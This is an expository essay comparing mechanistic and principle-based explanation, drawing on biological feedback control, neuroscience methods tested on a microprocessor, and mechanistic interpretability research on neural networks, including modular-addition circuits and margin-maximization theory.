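Rescorla's own example comes from psychology. In some models of vision, the brain combines the light reaching the eye with expectations from earlier experience. Such a model might explain why someone saw a green circle, since different light or different experience would have made them see something else. Siegel and Craver accept this as a causal explanation, but add that it doesn't explain how the brain comes to combine light and experience this way.

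Some regularities don't even explain individual events. Low tide regularly comes before high tide, and a falling barometer before a storm, but neither causes what follows.

Craver and Kaiser (2013), in *Mechanisms and Laws*, respond to a similar argument by Bert Leuridan, who doubts that mechanisms can replace laws in our understanding of science. They agree that biologists need stable regularities to make predictions and design experiments. But saying that a regularity is stable does not explain why it is. They also argue that a mechanism needn't behave regularly at all. A rusty chainsaw that rarely starts still has a mechanism that explains how it cuts when it does start.

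Integral feedback is more than a regularity in this sense, because its derivation explains why certain cells always return to their set points. The derivation also shows when they should fail to return, as when the correction slowly decays. Fisher's argument similarly explains why sex ratios are often even and why they can be uneven in insects that mate with their siblings.

### What the disagreement comes to

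Some of the disagreement is about words. One philosopher may call integral feedback a general principle and another an abstract mechanism, but both can use the same equations and expect the same experimental results. Fisher's argument is also only a limited challenge to mechanists, because Siegel and Craver accept explanations by past causes, including natural selection, as well as explanations by inner workings.

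Batterman and Rice's more substantial disagreement with mechanists is about whether an explanation has to show that the details it omits are irrelevant. Suppose two biologists know how the feedback works in *E. coli*, but only one knows that the bacterium would still adapt with twice as much CheR. She can answer a question about an intervention that the other can't, so by Woodward's standard she understands more. This supports Batterman and Rice, but it doesn't require a special kind of explanation, because the other biologist could find the answer by solving the equations of the mechanism he already knows.

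Mechanists have more difficulty with the proof that integral control is necessary. Suppose biologists had described every organism with robust perfect adaptation and found some form of integral control in each. They could still ask why they all have it. It might be a coincidence, or the organisms might have inherited it from a common ancestor. The theorem shows that, under its conditions, no system could achieve robust perfect adaptation without integral control. A description of existing mechanisms, however abstract, can't show this, because the theorem also covers mechanisms that don't exist.

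A biologist could reasonably ask why evolution has never produced such a system, and the theorem would answer that question, even if a mechanist might call it a fact of mathematics and not an explanation in biology. According to Siegel and Craver, Levy allows that some forms of understanding may in principle come neither from causes nor from inner workings. Mechanists can accept this exception without conceding much, because Machamer and colleagues never claimed that all explanations are mechanistic.

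However, the theorem doesn't explain why *E. coli* has integral feedback. We can infer the feedback from the bacterium's exact and robust adaptation, just as we can infer a flagpole's height from its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. To explain why the bacterium has the feedback, we would need to add that its ancestors survived better because they adapted well. We would also need a reason to think strong proportional feedback would not have served them as well.

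## Does seeing every part of a neural network explain what it does?

The case for explanatory frameworks rests largely on biologists having to guess which causes matter before they can measure them. Researchers can read and change every weight and activation in an artificial neural network, so they should not need a framework if frameworks only make up for missing data. A computer chip is a good test of this because researchers can see all its parts and engineers already know how it works.

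### A chip with no hidden parts

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Other researchers had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. This work produced a simulation accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the three games as three behaviours and recorded every transistor while each game started up.

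An engineer would explain the chip as a machine that fetches an instruction from memory, carries it out and then fetches the next. If the instruction is to add two numbers, an adder carries it out. The adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the few hundred others stopped one or two of the games. A neuroscientist who saw similar results in an animal might conclude that she had found the part responsible for a particular behavior, as if one transistor were responsible for Donkey Kong.

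They call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors belong to simple devices, such as adders, that any program can use. Suppose one transistor matters only when a sum needs an extra binary digit. Without that transistor, only games that do such a sum while starting up will fail to start. By Woodward's test, the transistor is a cause of Donkey Kong's starting. But knowing this doesn't tell us what the transistor does, or whether a fourth game would need it.

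Other methods gave equally misleading results. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though they had nothing directly to do with brightness. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, but the chip has only one physical type. The average activity of each region had brain-like rhythms, but these were only by-products of the computation.

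Jonas and Kording point out that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single calculation instead of starting a whole game. They also think that a researcher who understood binary numbers might have been able to search specifically for an adder. This supports the view that frameworks guide research, because the neuroscientist had complete data but lacked a good idea of what to look for.

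A mechanist can argue that this example fits their view too, because an adder is a part, and gates organised to add numbers are a mechanism. The methods failed to find the mechanism at the level where people can understand it, but that doesn't show that the explanation lies outside the mechanism.

### A broken radio

Fifteen years earlier, Lazebnik (2002), a biologist who studied how cells kill themselves, had made a similar argument as a joke. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, he imagined his colleagues trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components. They buy many working radios and remove one component at a time. One laboratory finds that the radio needs a long metal object and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds that the radio works without the metal object but needs one made of graphite. The laboratories argue until somebody discovers a switch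 that determines which of the two the radio needs. The objects are presumably aerials for different wavebands, but the biologists still don't know what an aerial is for, even though their experiments are all correct.

Removing parts sometimes helps to repair a radio, as when one component has burnt out and can be replaced. It is much less useful when several components are badly tuned, because the fault doesn't show in their appearance or connections. Lazebnik thought an engineer could still fix the radio, because engineers have a standard, quantitative language for circuits and can recognise an amplifier in a device they have never seen. He wanted a similar language for biology, where p53 seemed only to get more mysterious as the number of papers on it passed 23,000.

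The equations for integral feedback are a good example of what he had in mind, since they let a biologist recognise the same device in a bacterium and in the control of cholesterol. But Jonas and Kording had every quantity they could want, and it wasn't enough. The engineer also knows which devices to expect, because people design radios with amplifiers in them. Nobody designs the internal parts of a trained neural network, so they may not be of a familiar kind.

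### Features and circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope that networks nevertheless contain parts that people can understand. The basic unit is a *feature*, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes as an interpretable property that the network encodes, such as the presence of a curve in an image.

Many units in a neural network respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for features in the pattern of activity across many units rather than in single units. Suppose two units have activations of (2, 1) when an image contains fur and (1, 2) when it contains wheels, and stronger evidence for a feature multiplies both numbers by the same factor. An activation of (4, 5) is then one part fur and two parts wheels, since (2, 1) + 2 × (1, 2) = (4, 5). Each feature has its own *direction*, or fixed proportion between the activations,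 even though both units respond to both features.

A network may also have more features than units, in which case the features' directions overlap slightly. To find the features, researchers often train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite each activation pattern as a sum of a few features from a long list.

A *circuit* is a set of connected components that carries out an identifiable computation. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* describes how Cammarata and colleagues studied units that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image-classification network. They grouped the units in the first five layers into families and traced the connections between them. Units that respond to simple striped patterns feed into rough line detectors, which feed into detectors of lines and early curves, which feed into the curve detectors. The researchers then tried to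 build a new network from scratch using the algorithm they had inferred.

Jonas and Kording suggest that we understand part of a system when we can describe what it does accurately enough to replace it with an artificial component. Knowing only that Donkey Kong fails without an adder does not meet this demanding test, because nobody could build a replacement adder from that fact.

### Intervening on activations

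Researchers can learn about a network by observing its activations or by changing them. A common way to observe them is to train a *probe*, a small program that tries to predict some property of the input from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use it. Similarly, the brightness of the screen could be predicted from transistors that had nothing directly to do with it.

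To find out whether the network uses the information, a researcher can remove an activation (*ablation*) or replace it with the activation from another input (*patching*). *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes a mistake that could be studied this way. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label saying "phone" on it. Suppose a researcher runs CLIP on a plain apple and then on the labelled one, and in the second run replaces one unit's activation with its value from the first. If CLIP now outputs "apple", that unit helped to cause the mistake. If it still outputs "phone", the unit may be irrelevant, or the label may also affect the output by another route.

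Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. For example, if patching in the "phone" activations makes the network treat a plain apple as a phone, the activations can misrepresent what is in the picture. Information that is only a by-product of the computation would fail the second condition, even if a probe could read it accurately.

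### Studying a network like an organism

Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study sufficiently complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms. In much other work on explaining AI, researchers look for a method that suits each situation, such as highlighting the parts of an image that most affected an answer. In the CLIP example, highlighting would pick out the label without explaining why CLIP relied on it. Researchers explained this better by investigating the network and finding units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

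They recommend that researchers use the strategies of the life sciences by looking for patterns, dividing the system's behaviour into simpler functions, locating the components that perform them, and intervening to check. Rabiza applies Machamer and colleagues' definition of a mechanism to networks, and counts both single units and whole circuits as parts. He includes back-propagation, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, among the activities. But back-propagation seems to belong to the network's causal history, because it has normally stopped by the time the trained network classifies an image.

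The mapping works well, but it leaves the mechanists' old problem of deciding how far down an explanation should go. Rabiza says that this depends on practical considerations and the interests of the people who want the explanation, much as Machamer and colleagues leave the stopping point to each field. In a network, the obvious stopping point, a single unit, is a poor one. Everyone agrees on what a unit calculates, but that rarely helps to explain what the network does.

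Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that researchers should first describe a network's behaviour carefully, rather than treat it as a distraction from the mechanism, because a mechanism is always a mechanism *for* something. Cases where a network fails can also help to distinguish between algorithms that usually give the same answer.

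They also note that "feature" can mean either something inside the network, such as a direction, or what that thing represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the *vehicle* and the second the *content*. The difference matters for interventions because a researcher can change only the vehicle directly. She may be right that a direction affects the output but wrong about what the direction represents.

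### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation in mechanistic interpretability by four requirements:

- It explains the network itself, and not the larger software system around it.
- It is *ontic*, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It gives a step-by-step causal chain from input to output.
- It is falsifiable, so a test could show that it is wrong.

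An explanation can correctly predict a neural network's outputs but be wrong about how the network computes them. For example, two programs can both return 42 for 6 × 7, though one adds up seven sixes and the other looks up the answer in a table. An explanation that describes the wrong program would predict the output but not the intermediate results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* if it matches the network's activations at each layer, for a given range of inputs.

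They expect such explanations to exist because networks generalise to inputs that were not in their training data. To do this, a network must have picked up regularities, which allow a shorter description. By contrast, if a network has memorised a million random ten-digit phone numbers, we might explain briefly how it looks up a number, but no description that reproduces all the numbers could be much shorter than the list.

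Even a short description might be impossible for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add an assumption, the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems; in its weak form, it is that they can understand most of it. The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that no amount of effort could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that interpretability depends on at least the weak form, but they offer no argument for either form.

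### What makes one explanation better?

Researchers with complete access to a network can still disagree about how to explain it. Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. studied networks trained on the same mathematical task and gave contradictory explanations of the same network, both apparently valid. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use this case to argue that the field needs criteria for choosing between explanations, including accuracy, simplicity and success on new data.

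One is *co-explanation*, which measures how well an explanation accounts for several observations together, beyond how well it accounts for each alone. It is the logarithm of

P(all the observations)/[P(first) × P(second) × …],

where each probability assumes that the explanation is true. Suppose that two odd behaviours each occur in half of the networks of a certain type. An explanation with two unrelated causes gives a probability of ¼ that a network has both. If the explanation is instead that a single circuit produces both, the probability is ½. The two explanations do equally well on each behaviour alone, but the second has a co-explanation of log₂(½ ÷ ¼), or 1 bit, and the first has none.

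An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small change would improve its score, which is the logarithm of its accuracy, minus its complexity. For example, an added exception might improve the fit by 3 bits but take 8 bits to state, so the score would fall by 5. Critics of the mutation theory of cancer complained about epicycles, and this score measures whether an extra assumption improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity.

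The third criterion is whether an explanation appeals to general laws or principles about networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition contrasts causal explanations with explanations by general law, but the criterion is compatible with it if an explanation must describe the causal chain and is better when it also connects the chain to a general principle. They say researchers neglect such principles, along with simplicity and unification, and recommend looking for them. Their account therefore allows general principles a larger role in explanation than the definition suggests.

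A framework can also affect how simple an explanation is. In their formula, the length of an explanation depends on the background theory of the person giving it. "This part is an adder" is a short explanation for someone who knows binary arithmetic, but anyone else would also need the arithmetic explained. So two researchers with different background knowledge could agree on all the facts and still disagree about which explanation is simpler.

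### How many features does a network have?

The two contradictory explanations can't both be entirely right, so further tests should help to choose between them. Mechanists face a harder case when two different descriptions both fit the network, as often happens with sparse autoencoders.

A researcher might add a third direction, (1, 1), for metal, to the earlier directions for fur, (2, 1), and wheels, (1, 2). She could then describe the activation (3, 3) as one part fur and one part wheels, or as three parts metal. The next layer receives the same two numbers either way. A sparse autoencoder tends to produce the second description because it uses fewer features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses this method has already accepted the theory that features add together and that only a few are active at once.

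The number of features also depends on the researcher's settings. With a short list, the autoencoder might find one feature for dogs, and with a longer list it might find separate features for terriers and poodles. Williams and colleagues say that researchers often treat this *feature splitting* as a failure to find the network's true features, but they themselves see no reason to expect one true set. Biologists can describe a nerve cell as firing or describe the ion channels that make it fire, and neither is the only real description. Researchers should instead judge a set of features by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

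This is the best example so far of a framework in the selecting role. Researchers might seriously use either set of features, unlike Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons, and the network's activations alone don't determine which set to use, though the researcher's question often does. For example, explaining why a network confuses terriers with poodles requires the finer features, but explaining why it confuses dogs with wolves may not.

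Evidence can support the assumption of sparseness too. The metal feature is a useful part for an explanation if changing it alters the network's answers about metal and little else, but not if the effects are scattered over unrelated answers. Researchers therefore use the framework to select parts first, but experiments can show that they selected badly.

### When other components compensate

Even if researchers agree on the parts, removing one can give a misleading measure of what it does. *Attention heads* are components that let a language model move information from one word to another. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that when Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed attention heads, later components partly made up for the loss. The amount of this *self-repair* varied between inputs.

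Suppose head A normally adds 4 to the score for the right answer. Head B normally adds nothing, but adds 3 if A is missing.

| Intervention | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Remove A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Remove B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Remove A and hold B at its usual value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing A lowers the score by only 1, so A looks unimportant, even though it normally makes the entire contribution. Removing B has no effect. The last row gives A's normal contribution because B can't respond to A's removal there.

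All of these measurements are correct. The second row shows what would happen if A failed, which matters to an engineer worried about reliability. A researcher who wants to know how the network gets its answer needs the last row, which shows what A contributes while everything works. A drug that blocks the EGFR protein raises the same problem, because other proteins can carry the growth signal. The problem is easier to solve in a network because a researcher can hold B fixed, which is rarely possible with a protein in a living cell.

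Intervening on a part can also make it seem more important than it is. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which suddenly silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupted their singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recovered their song. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits further along, so its immediate effect was not a good measure of what the region itself contributed to singing.

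### From an effect to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for getting from such results to a mechanism, plus a "Principle 0" that applies to all of them:

0. Results depend partly on how researchers measure. The outcome of patching, for instance, can change with the way they alter the input or score the output.
1. The choice of part is a hypothesis. A computation may belong to a single unit, a circuit or a pattern across many units, and researchers should check the alternatives.
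2. Information can be present without being used.
3. Showing that a part has an effect does not show what role it plays. Researchers should state the proposed role and work out what else ought to change if they are right.
4. Knowing each part's role does not show how the parts are organised.
5. Researchers should find out what stays the same across conditions, and then reconsider their original choice of part.

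An experiment on mice illustrates the fourth principle. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, a region on each side of its brain is active in preparation. When experimenters briefly silenced the region on one side, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both sides, activity did not recover before the wait ended. So either side can preserve the plan and restore the other, which silencing only one side would not have shown.

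The fifth principle allows for multiple realizability, where different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which language models' algorithms stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, while the components that carried them out changed. An explanation of the algorithm would then apply more widely than one that named particular attention heads, which would apply to one model at one stage of training.

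These principles would have prevented most of the mistakes about the chip. The first would have raised doubts about choosing single transistors, the second about the apparent response to brightness, and the third about the Donkey Kong transistor. But nobody would have got the idea of an adder from them. Hu and colleagues tell researchers to state a hypothesis about what a part does and test it, but researchers need a source for the hypothesis, such as computer science, mathematics or earlier work on networks. This is a strong argument that frameworks guide research even when no data are missing. It gives less support to the idea that frameworks select the relevant parts, because under these principles experiments should decide whether the chosen parts were the right ones.

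### How much of a network can anyone explain?

Researchers also disagree about whether they could ever explain a whole network. Optimists often rely on a comparison with software. Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field whom Rabiza quotes, wrote that a network's parameters are "in some sense a binary computer program". Programmers can sometimes work out what such a program does without its original code. Kästner and Crook are similarly ambitious and say mechanistic interpretability aims for explanations that "capture the entire functional structure of trained models".

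The comparison with software is encouraging but limited, because a trained network never had a human-readable version. People usually write a program in a language they can read, and a computer then translates it into binary. A researcher who works backward from the binary knows that a readable version once existed.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka say that most research deals with fragments of the goal, such as locating a feature or finding a circuit, and that these "fall short of providing a holistic understanding". This could mean that the work is unfinished or that the goal is out of reach. We can't tell which from the small explanations that have succeeded, because researchers may have begun with the easiest parts.

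Critics such as Hendrycks and Hiscott have called the field "reductionist". Williams and colleagues reject the charge because a mechanism can have parts at many levels, and researchers don't have to treat the lowest as the most real. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a mechanistic explanation must list every weight, but it doesn't address the more serious worry that a network might be too complicated to understand at any level. That worry is a doubt about the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which is still supported by only a limited number of successes.

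The disagreement also depends on what counts as a full explanation. Researchers already have a complete causal account of every calculation, in the weights and the program that runs them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this as knowing a network completely at its lowest level without understanding it. An explanation that a person can understand has to leave something out, and how much depends on its purpose. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who says "There is no such thing as interpreting a neural network," only interpreting it at a given scale of precision. An explanation that fails on one input in a hundred can be good enough for steering a model's tone, but not for guaranteeing that the model never does something dangerous.

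The range of inputs also matters. Jonas and Kording recorded the chip only while three games started up, so they could not determine the function of parts that those games never used. Similarly, an explanation that is faithful to a network on ordinary text may fail on unusual text, where different circuits become active. Researchers can run any input they think of, but they can't check every possible input for such failures.

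Even a full explanation of the network would not cover everything an AI system does. A language model produces probabilities for the next piece of text, and other software uses them to choose that piece, runs commands or passes messages between several models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare groups of models to flocks of birds and markets, whose behaviour is hard to work out by studying their members one at a time. To explain why such a group did something, researchers would have to treat the messages between the models as part of the mechanism.

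## What does a theory add once a network's algorithm is known?

Researchers have almost fully explained one kind of tiny neural network, which only does modular addition. It adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number *p*. People do the same sum with *p* = 12 when they work out that five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Researchers already know most of the mechanism, so answering the remaining questions about these networks takes more than identifying further parts.

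### Adding with waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do these sums with *p* = 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, and they trained it on 30 per cent of them. They concluded that it adds two numbers, *a* and *b*, in four steps:

1. It turns each number into waves, such as cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). The frequency *w* is 2π*k*/*p* for some whole number *k*, and the network uses several values of *k*.
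2. It combines these into waves for the sum, using the rule that cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and a similar rule for the sine.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it calculates cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).
4. It adds up these scores over all its frequencies. The answer with the highest total wins.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when *c* is the right remainder.

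Suppose *p* is 7, *a* is 3 and *b* is 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. There are only three different frequencies to use, because *k* and 7 − *k* give the same cosine.

| Possible answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

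One frequency is enough to get the right answer, but it wins by only 0.38. With all three, it wins by 3.5.

A single frequency does even worse when *p* is 113. At *k* = 14, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112, almost a whole turn of 113. At *k* = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the two waves nearly cancel. An answer that is too high by 16 scores well at both frequencies, but at *k* = 52 it scores −0.56. The network used these three frequencies and two others.

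The evidence for this account is strong. The network did worse than guessing when Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies from its scores, and its error fell by 70 per cent when they deleted everything else. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 units in its middle layer with values from simple wave formulas, and the network was just as accurate. This comes close to passing Jonas and Kording's replacement test.

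### Would another network do the same?

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. All four used waves, but each had its own three or four frequencies. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then reported a bigger difference. They used *p* = 59 and compared ordinary transformers with a version whose attention was fixed to treat both inputs equally.

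They gave the name *Clock* to the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, because it adds angles around a circle. They found another method, the *Pizza*, in the networks with fixed attention. It takes the midpoint between two points on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 + 3 = 4, and 12 + 4 and 6 + 10 also equal 4 because 16 wraps around to 4. The midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line from 2 to 8, so a network can find the sum by finding which line the midpoint is on.

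This method has a weakness. The numbers 5 and 11 also add up to 4, but they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every such line. In the Pizza, the score for each frequency is therefore

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where the new factor shrinks to almost nothing for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a fixed-attention network to one circle at a time, this formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its outputs, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. The network gets around the weakness by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. It got 33 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three.

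Zhong and colleagues could turn one method into the other by gradually changing how much of the attention they left free to vary. They suggested that attention makes it easy to do the multiplication used in the Clock, while the other layers are better at the simpler operations used in the Pizza.

If Zhong and colleagues were right, a small change in design can produce a different mechanism with the same perfect results, which would be a clear case of multiple realizability. But in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined two of the networks Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind. They grouped all the units with the same frequency and plotted each group's activity for every pair of inputs. The points should lie on a circle if the network had already added the angles, as in the Clock, and fill a disc if it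 had only averaged them. They filled a disc in both networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

This is good evidence that both networks do much the same thing at that stage. It changes the account of the second of the four steps but not of the final cosine scores, so the original account seems to have been right about the network's outputs and partly wrong about how it reached them. The two kinds of network still differ. For instance, Zhong and colleagues found that the score for the right answer depended on the distance between the inputs much more in the Pizza network than in the other. We could call them two mechanisms or two versions of one, depending on how finely we want to describe them.

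This evidence also has a gap. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained, and between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones, passed their strict test for arranging the numbers in circles. Some of the rest used lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left these for later because circles were their main interest. This was reasonable, but it is also an example of a framework guiding research, because the success of one explanation influenced which networks they tried to explain next.

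### One abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the variants all follow one general plan. The plan resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about identifying a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it has to be 10.

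A prime number such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a network can use waves to do something similar to dividing by factors. A unit responds to a group of answers that are close together on the circle for its frequency. Units with different frequencies respond to different groups, and after a few frequencies only one answer is in all the right groups.

McCracken and colleagues had originally expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever *p* has factors. They found that the networks did favour frequencies that divide *p*, but often learned only one of them, alongside others that didn't divide it. So they broadened the hypothesis to cover approximate groups. Broadening a hypothesis to fit awkward results can leave it with nothing to predict, but this one still made a prediction that could have failed. They proved that, if frequencies are random, the right answer beats every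 rival by more than *d* per frequency, with probability at least *q*, whenever the number of frequencies is greater than

(2 ln *p* − 2 ln(2 − 2*q*))/(ln(π/*d*) − 1).

If *q* is ½ and *d* is 0.1, four frequencies are enough for *p* = 113, and eight for *p* = 11,300. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of *p*, and the number in the trained networks grew the same way.

This explains why so few frequencies can be enough, whichever ones a network has. A mechanist can accept the plan as a mechanism schema. McCracken and colleagues think the plan may extend to related tasks, including one that Chughtai's and Stander's groups explained in contradictory ways. Chughtai's group argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that networks use a generalised version of the wave algorithm for that task too. McCracken and colleagues side with Stander's group, which found circuits based on exact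 groups of answers.

### Why waves?

None of this explains why networks use waves. A network could add correctly in other ways, for example with units that each mix many frequencies. But waves appear repeatedly, and *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports them even in networks that process their inputs one after another.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derived the waves from a general principle. A network's *margin* is the smallest gap, across all inputs, between its score for the right answer and its score for the closest wrong one. Making all the weights larger increases the margin without improving the network, so they compared networks with the same total weight size. They measured size so that a unit's contribution to the total grows at the same rate as its output.

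The example with *p* = 7 shows why using every frequency gives the largest margin. Suppose the total strength is fixed, so a network can use one frequency at full strength, two at half strength or three at a third. The margin is 0.38 with one frequency and 0.80 with two. With all three, the right answer scores 1 and every wrong answer scores −0.17, so the margin is 1.17.

Each unit, however, contributes most to the average margin when it uses a single frequency. A unit has one set of weights for *a*, one for *b* and one for the answer. Morwani and colleagues showed that its contribution depends, at each frequency, on the product of the strengths of these three sets. The unit's budget limits the sum of the squares of the strengths. Suppose that each strength is 1 when the unit spends its whole budget on one frequency, which makes the product 1. If the unit divides the same budget equally between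 two frequencies, each strength falls to 1/√2, or about 0.71. The product at each frequency is then about 0.35, and the two products add up to about 0.71, which is less than the 1 it gets from a single frequency.

They proved the full result for networks trained on every possible sum, with one layer of at least 4(*p* − 1) units that each square their input. In any such network with the largest possible margin, every active unit uses a single wave, and the network as a whole uses every frequency. Networks they trained under these conditions came close to the predicted margin and had the predicted waves. In more ordinary networks, about 90 per cent of the strength of a typical unit's input weights was at one frequency.

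The prediction that networks use every frequency fails for the transformers. With *p* = 113 there are 56 frequencies, but Nanda and colleagues found that each network used only three to five. These networks had 512 units, more than the 448 that the theorem requires, so a shortage of units isn't the reason. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies falls sharply if the network has an extra layer or can learn its own representation of the inputs. They say they don't know why, even though researchers can read every weight.

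The theory of *neural collapse* is even more general and has the same problem. It describes how networks that sort inputs into classes often end up with the classes all equally far apart in their final layers. This arrangement takes one dimension fewer than there are classes, or 112 dimensions for 113 possible answers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that networks trained on modular addition instead arrange the answers in a two-dimensional circle. The theory does fit the example with *p* = 7 when all three frequencies are present, because every wrong answer then gets the same score and the three circles take up six dimensions. It fails when a network uses only a few of the available frequencies.

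### Does the margin explain the waves?

The margin argument resembles Fisher's explanation of even sex ratios. It explains why networks that start from many different random weights end up with the same kind of unit, without following any one network's history. Both arguments also depend on a premise about how the population or network changes. Fisher's argument requires the tendency to have sons to be inherited, and the argument by Morwani and colleagues requires training to favour large margins.

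This premise has some support. Researchers often add a small penalty for large weights during training, and an existing theorem shows that, as the penalty shrinks toward zero, the margin of the best network under the training rule approaches the largest possible. But training doesn't always find the best network. Other evidence comes from Nanda and colleagues, whose transformers memorised their training examples within about 1,400 passes through the data but got new sums right only after about 10,000. The wave circuit grew gradually in between, and pressure toward smaller weights then removed the memorised answers. Without this pressure, or something like it, the networks never learned to do new sums. The pressure is therefore a cause of their success by Woodward's test, but this doesn't show that the margin in particular causes the waves.

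He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, offer a different explanation, based on the training process. They mostly studied networks with 512 units and *p* = 23. Each unit starts with random weights that mix all 11 frequencies. During training, every frequency grows, but at a different rate. The one strongest at the start, and whose input and output waves are best aligned, grows exponentially faster than the others and soon dominates the unit. Different units end up with different frequencies because they started with different weights.

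The two explanations are compatible but may not be equally important. The analysis by He and colleagues concerns the early part of training, when the weights are still small. If a unit settles on its frequency before the network can do the sums, a preference for large margins can't have given the unit its wave, though it might still explain why the wave lasts. Checking when units settle, and whether they change frequency later, would help to decide how much the preference for large margins explains.

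He and colleagues describe a mechanism that operates during training rather than when the finished network adds two numbers. A mechanist could therefore say that "why waves?" is a question about the network's causal history, and that the answer is another mechanism. This seems right if the question is why a particular unit has frequency 14.

A record of every network anyone has trained would show that none had learned some other correct method, but not why. The margin theorem also covers networks that nobody has trained. It shows that, under its conditions, no method without single-frequency units could achieve as large a margin with the same total weight, much as another theorem shows that robust perfect adaptation requires integral control. The margin theorem is a good candidate for an explanation, but it explains the result only where training favours large margins, and researchers have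 to study training to find out where that is.

### A physics of learning

Some researchers want a theory of training that applies far beyond modular addition. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is beginning to emerge, and they propose to call it *learning mechanics*. They point to simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, simple laws that relate a network's performance to its size and data, and patterns that recur in networks of different designs. The theory would predict broad statistics of training, much as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

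Proponents of learning mechanics compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they expect each field to help the other. A theory of training could help interpretability researchers by identifying which variables matter in a large network. Proponents don't claim that such a theory is finished, and engineers have so far made little use of it in building networks.

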